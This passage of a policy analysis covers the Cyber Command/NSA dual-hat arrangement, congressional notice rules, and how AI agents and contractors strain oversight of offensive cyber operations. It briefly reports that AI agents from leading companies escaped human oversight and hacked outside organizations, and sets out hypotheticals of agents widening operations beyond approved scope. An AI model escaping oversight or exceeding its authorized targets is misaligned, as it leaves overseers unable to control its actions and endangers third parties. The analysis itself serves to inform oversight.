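It is harder to say whether one person can judge fairly between the two missions. In 2018 the complaint was that intelligence gathering had the advantage. Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, told CyberScoop that intelligence officials had resisted Cyber Command's plans because they feared losing sources, and that they usually won. The process required consulting the leaders of both organizations, but the same man led both, which Rosenbach called circular and "certainly slanted". Representative Jim Langevin thought the agencies had good reason to protect their capabilities but could be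 "over-protective" and miss chances to act.

Others feared the opposite. A former NSA employee told C4ISRNET that some colleagues disliked the militarization of their work, because the agency was supposed to serve every military branch and command equally. Special operations forces worked with the CIA but could carry out their missions without it, the former employee said, whereas Cyber Command depended wholly on the NSA. Jennifer Napper, a retired general who had served at Cyber Command, thought the two organizations' roles were unlikely to blur. Troops fighting the Islamic State could use drones for their own surveillance, she said, so military hackers should have their own tools for gathering tactical intelligence while the NSA worked on national problems. Her argument makes sense where the tools are separate, but it is less convincing for an operation that depends on access the NSA built.

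The pressure to attack may now be growing. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can fulfill, as Otto reported in *Pentagon cyber chief* (2026). More requests probably mean more occasions to ask to use the NSA's access to a target. The dual-hat arrangement makes the balance between operations and intelligence depend heavily on the judgment of one officer, Rudd, and outsiders rarely see enough of his decisions to tell which he favors.

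### What it would take to end the arrangement

Section 1642 of the fiscal 2017 defense act bars the Secretary of Defense from ending the dual-hat arrangement until he and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs certify to Congress that a split would not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness. They must also certify that the command has met a list of conditions, which Congress tightened in the fiscal 2020 defense act. Most of these concern whether the command can operate without relying on the NSA. It must have adequate infrastructure of its own, working systems for planning operations and preventing them from interfering with one another, and enough tools and accesses, with the ability to acquire or develop more. Its teams must have shown that they can carry out the department's cyber missions.

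The required certification about risk concerns Cyber Command, not the NSA. A split that hurt the command could therefore fail the test even if it helped intelligence collection. When Obama signed the act, he objected that section 1642 put "unnecessary and bureaucratic" burdens on a decision that belonged to the executive branch.

Trump nearly ended the dual-hat arrangement in the last days of his first term, but military leaders resisted, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. His advisers revived the idea of a split before his second term. They dropped it informally in 2025, after senior national security officials concluded that it would take too much time and money.

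Congress added another obstacle to splitting the two jobs that December. Section 1508 of the fiscal 2026 defense act bars the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish the responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight" of Cyber Command's commander. The Record interpreted this as effectively preserving the dual-hat, although the quoted words do not mention the NSA. A president who wanted a split could argue that running the NSA is a separate job, so giving it to someone else takes nothing from the commander. The stronger argument is that the commander would lose direct control of people and accesses his operations depend on.

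Section 1508's duration may be a bigger weakness, because bars of this kind usually apply to one year's money. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar bar in July 2025 that covered only fiscal 2026 funds, according to the bill tracker Congress.wiki. That fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026, so section 1508 may now offer little protection unless Congress renews it. Section 1642 has no such time limit. Rounds himself had told CyberScoop in 2018 that "separating the hats" was the right direction, because spies want to stay hidden while the military sometimes needs to show itself to deter an enemy.

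Since 2022, Congress has required the Secretary of Defense to brief the defense committees every year on the relationship between Cyber Command and the NSA. The requirement does not extend to the intelligence committees.

### Changes around the dual-hat in 2026

In September 2026 Rudd told NSA staff that he was replacing the agency's directorates with five mission centers, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) cites anonymous sources as saying that Rudd had set a 30-day deadline for the changes and that the centers should be fully working by January. The main aim is to get intelligence to military users faster. The agency has lost nearly 2,000 staff since Trump returned to office, according to Intelligence Online. Nakasone called an overhaul "probably necessary" but said its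 success would depend on how the agency carried it out.

The plan gives some support to critics who fear that military needs will crowd out other intelligence work, though supplying the armed forces with intelligence has long been part of the NSA's job. But Matishak's sources expected the agency's elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, to join the global intelligence center rather than the one for combat support, which might help protect accesses used for long-term collection. The sources could not say how the reorganization would change the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command, though Rudd would still lead both.

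Another dispute is over who should supply Cyber Command's personnel. The existing military services recruit and train most of them, and members of both parties complain that too few arrive ready for the work. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed creating a Cyber Force within the Army, but the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected her amendment 14 to 13. Nine Democrats and four Republicans supported it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (2026). Opponents mainly wanted to wait for a National Academies study due later in the year, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. An outside commission had estimated that the new service would need about 33,000 troops and cost up to $11 billion to create.

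A Cyber Force would not by itself end the dual-hat. It would recruit and train troops, and Cyber Command would still direct them in operations. But over time, more skilled military hackers could make the command less dependent on the NSA, and that dependence is one of the main reasons for having a single leader.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill would order an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organization and resources for its "expanding authorities and responsibilities". The cyber operations section of the committee's summary lists no change to the dual-hat arrangement. The bill was apparently still pending in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees. The fiscal 2026 act already required the Pentagon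 to hold exercises comparing different ways to command cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Before anyone splits the posts, those exercises could test how two leaders would settle a dispute over shared access.

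## What changes when AI agents or contractors carry out the operation?

The use of AI does not by itself trigger any of the approval and notice rules described so far. Section 3093 of Title 50 and sections 394, 395, 396 and 484 of Title 10 apply equally whether a person or a program decides which server to enter next. But Congress wrote them with human planners in mind, so they are harder to apply to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself and chooses each action based on what it finds. Private companies that break into foreign networks for the government raise a separate problem, because different committees may oversee their work.

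### What the military has fielded and what it plans

Cyber Command requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, as Matishak reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026). The budget documents justify the money in largely defensive terms, on the grounds that operators need AI to process large volumes of data, spot malicious activity and respond faster than people could alone.

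Cyber Command's chief AI officer is also responsible for offense. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the first to hold the job, described pilot tests of commercial AI models in an April 2026 interview for Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. The command was also building systems to let operators switch between models, including Chinese ones. Novotny said the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", meaning one that acts with no person checking it.

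Ronzelle Green replaced Novotny in September. Current and former officials told Matishak they weren't sure where the command's AI work was centered, and one command official said everyone was "doing their own 'home brew' thing". Congressional committees will presumably find such scattered projects hard to track too.

The most detailed public account of AI agents in cyber operations concerns network defense. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command, the Army's cyber force, set up a small group called Task Force Lexington to build agents. Cyber Protection Teams defend networks, and by October the task force had "mapped out" a complete one made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). It has built and trained these agents, run them in a test environment, and gradually let agents work on the Army's own network, where people check their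 work and retrain them. The Army had also narrowed over 100 submissions to two companies for Project Griffin, which is meant to supply more agents for network defense, and was about to name the two companies.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that none of the command's AI agents had yet strayed, and that an agent could finish in two days what took a support officer six months. He gave no details of the task. Ceder (2026) quoted him in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* as saying that "all work right now" has a human in the loop. A board inside the command decides which routine tasks agents may do unsupervised, and Eubank expects to loosen the limits gradually. Human oversight is therefore a policy that commanders can change, and none of the statutes examined here would require them to tell Congress when they do.

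Much less is public about offensive operations. Ceder reported that Army Cyber Command uses AI to attack networks as well as defend them, but did not describe an attack. Testifying to the House Armed Services Committee in April 2026, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief called for AI "across the range of cyber operations" and for automating work in "lower risk areas" (Sutton, 2026). None of these officials described an agent carrying out an American attack on a foreign network, so the cases below are hypothetical.

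### Four legal tests applied to an agent

The following analysis is an interpretation of the statutory wording, not settled law. Suppose the Secretary of Defense approves a six-week Cyber Command plan to disrupt the foreign logistics network from the earlier examples, and an AI agent carries it out. The agent enters the network through a freight company in a third country, maps it, and corrupts delivery schedules on eleven separate days, choosing the times itself.

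Even without AI agents, it is unclear whether section 395 treats a long campaign as one operation or several, so the Pentagon might have to send the defense committees one notice or as many as eleven. Human teams tend to finish a task, report back and ask permission for the next one. A lawyer can use those stopping points to tell one operation from another, but an agent working continuously under a single order may not produce any. The more natural reading treats the plan as the operation, since the section refers to the military's plan. Under that reading, Congress would receive fewer notices as approvals became longer and broader.

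Section 396 fills only part of this gap, because it covers only capabilities that a military department has approved for use as weapons. An agent might write new code during the operation to damage a server. If the department approved the agent itself as the weapon, the damage would probably trigger a notice. If it approved only a fixed set of tools, the wording allows a literal reader to conclude that the new code requires no notice, because nobody reviewed it. Congress almost certainly did not intend that result.

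The risk ratings in section 395 are also harder to apply when an agent chooses the route. Human teams' planners usually know the intended route when they rate the risks. Here they might have rated the plan as low risk before the agent chose the freight company, whose government could be an American ally. On one reading, the rating at approval governs, so the operation stays outside section 395. On the other, the duty to assess risk continues, because the section covers an operation that "is determined to" carry a medium or high risk and sets no date for the determination.

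Section 395 has a separate test for operations that turn out to cause medium or high collateral effects, which would cover an agent that accidentally shut down a hospital. But the section includes retaliation and detection only as probabilities, so a risky route that happened to cause no collateral harm might never lead to a notice. Planners could avoid the problem by rating the worst path the agent is allowed to take. Novotny gave Axios a similar answer, saying that if the command trained a model to hack an entire country, it would know "going in" about hospitals and schools. This works for sites that planners can list in advance, but less well for a freight server that turns out to handle a hospital's deliveries too.

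Suppose the NSA runs the agent and tells it to copy shipping records. The "primary purpose" test was already hard to apply to a worm that could both spy and sabotage, but its developers at least had to build in the sabotage. An agent that can navigate a network and issue commands can usually also delete files, so its capabilities are weak evidence of its purpose. It probably makes more sense to judge purpose by what officials told the agent to do. Written instructions and activity logs might make an agent's purpose easier to establish than a human hacker's.

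The instruction-based test is hard to apply when the order is conditional. The NSA might tell the agent to collect records but to disable the network if troops start moving toward a border. For months the agent only collects, and a lawyer could say that its primary purpose is still intelligence. Once the agent disables the network, the operation looks like covert action, and it is too late for a presidential finding. The safer reading is that the president must sign the finding before anyone gives the agent the conditional order. If Cyber Command gives the same order, section 394 can treat the preparation as part of a military operation. It would still be unclear whether the months of copying records count as intelligence collection that the intelligence committees should be told about.

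The fourth test applies to the CIA. Suppose a finding authorizes it to disrupt the foreign state's military supplies, and its AI agent moves from the rail network to a port and then to a fuel company abroad. Whether this is a "significant undertaking" that requires notice depends partly on whether it uses significant money or other resources. Extending a human operation to twenty more targets takes staff and money, which draws attention to the change. An AI agent might do it for little more than the cost of computing, so resource use may no longer show that the operation has grown.

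The factors on loss of life, exposure of sources and diplomatic damage still apply, but someone has to weigh them before the agent moves on. Reading the finding to cover every target within its wording would leave almost nothing to report as a significant undertaking. The White House could instead have the agent stop at each new country or type of target until a person decides whether notice is due.

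A natural reply to all four problems is that responsibility stays with the commander who approved the mission. On this view, an agent is a tool, and officers shouldn't use it unless they can roughly predict what it will do. Military software has long acted without a person directing each step, as worms do when they spread. Eubank takes a related position when he says his command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and limits what it can do.

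This is a good answer to who is to blame when an agent goes wrong, and it gives commanders a reason to keep orders narrow. But it doesn't settle whether Congress must be notified, which depends on where an operation ends and what risk it carries. A commander can accept full responsibility without ever telling Congress. Narrow orders are not a complete safeguard either. DefenseScoop noted that agents from leading AI companies had already escaped human oversight and hacked outside organizations.

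### The AI rules that do exist

Congress has passed rules on military AI, but they mostly concern buying, testing and securing it. The Congressional Research Service summarizes five relevant sections of the fiscal 2026 defense act:

- Section 1512 requires a Pentagon-wide policy on the security and governance of AI systems. It must address dangers such as data poisoning, where someone corrupts the data that a model learns from, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions.
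- Section 1533 creates a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards, testing and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles.
- Section 1542 adds AI investments to the annual reviews of the Cyber Command commander's control over certain budgets.
- Section 6602 directs intelligence officials to identify AI systems that one agency uses and others could adopt.
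- Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of AI in intelligence work, covering lawfulness and safety among other things.

None of these provisions, as summarized, changes who approves a cyber operation or when Congress learns of it, though they may affect operations indirectly. A model that fails a test under section 1533 might never reach an operator, and reviewers could use section 1542 to see how much money is going into AI. But even if an agent passes every test, the Pentagon may still be unsure whether its work counts as one operation or several.

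The president's main directive on the subject, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, has the same limit. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where "controllable" means that people can monitor and correct what a system does. The memorandum gives less support than it seems to for the view that responsibility stays with the commander. It makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but in context the phrase refers to obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismissed even those assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

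NSPM-11 contains no public rule on approving cyber operations or notifying Congress of them. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The directive's 2023 edition excluded cyberspace capabilities. An update could end that exclusion, but the directive covers the design and fielding of weapons, not individual missions. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could contain operational rules.

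### Private companies and the committees that would oversee them

Two measures from 2026 would have companies do some of the hacking. President Trump put one into effect on August 12 with a memorandum on foreign criminal groups. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed the other, a pilot program under Cyber Command, in its fiscal 2027 defense bill.

| | August 2026 program | Senate pilot |
|---|---|---|
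| Who directs the companies | The Justice and Homeland Security departments | Cyber Command |
| What companies may do | Spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems | Gain and keep access to foreign systems, without causing effects |
| Main oversight committees | Judiciary and homeland security committees | Defense committees |
| Status in early December 2026 | In effect as policy | Apparently not law |

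Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), each department appoints a director, and a company may not act until the directors have reviewed the proposed operation and approved it in writing. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If a company discovers that it has exceeded the approval, for instance by reaching a computer in the United States, the program's procedures must require it to stop and report to the government at once.

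Section 395 has no comparable duty to stop, so on paper these companies face a stricter rule than Cyber Command does. But the companies' duty begins only when they discover the problem, and an agent might do a great deal before then. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026), the lawyers Cooper and Chertoff warned that an agent that bypasses its limits would be acting outside government supervision, which could expose the company to significant liability. Federal anti-hacking law exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but Cooper and Chertoff noted that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects a company working for those agencies.

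The memorandum names no committee of Congress. The directors must send a yearly status report to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director, with the first due by early February 2027. The judiciary and homeland security committees can demand information because they oversee the two departments, but the memorandum does not require that they receive 48-hour notice. The defense committees don't receive that notice either, because section 395 covers only operations by the armed forces.

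The intelligence committees could claim a right to be notified if an operation counted as an intelligence activity or covert action. The government would probably rely on the exception for traditional law enforcement, though it is debatable whether secret attacks by companies on foreign computers qualify as traditional. According to Cooper and Chertoff, law enforcement agencies have usually acted against criminal networks with court authorization, foreign partners or both.

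Under the memorandum, officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly run by one, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Hackers who work partly for a foreign state could therefore become targets of the program. If Cyber Command attacked the same hackers, treating them as that state's proxies, the defense committees might be entitled to notice within 48 hours.

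Contractors already supply hacking tools, but the "hands-on-keyboard" work is reserved for uniformed personnel, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). The Senate pilot would let contractors break into foreign systems and maintain access to them, using their own equipment but under Cyber Command's direction.

Supporters of using contractors mainly want more capacity. Gaining access to a target can take months or years. In Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026), Stanford researcher Herbert Lin said that Cyber Command can't penetrate everything a president might want to attack. Charlie Moore, the command's former deputy commander, stressed that Title 10 operators would keep direct control. He hopes that contractors will eventually cause effects too, which current law doesn't allow.

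The objections concern how foreign governments would view the work and who would oversee it. Gary Brown, formerly Cyber Command's senior lawyer, said that contractors who hack from their own systems could become legitimate military targets. A former military cyber commander said that overseeing the pilot would require significant attention from people, not AI. Kurt Sanger, another former lawyer at the command, thought the idea less controversial and compared access with a minor trespass. But he added that access is "not the same as intel gathering", because it is a step toward causing an effect.

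Sanger's distinction suggests that the defense committees would oversee the pilot, although the intelligence committees could object if contractors spent most of their time copying data. The defense committees might get little notice, because companies in the pilot would handle preparatory access, which section 395 may not cover. Congress is least likely to hear promptly about this part of an operation.

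Democrats blocked the Senate bill on July 14 over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Eight days later the House passed its version 216 to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the Senate measure by its bill number. Both chambers would have to agree on a single text before the pilot could become law.
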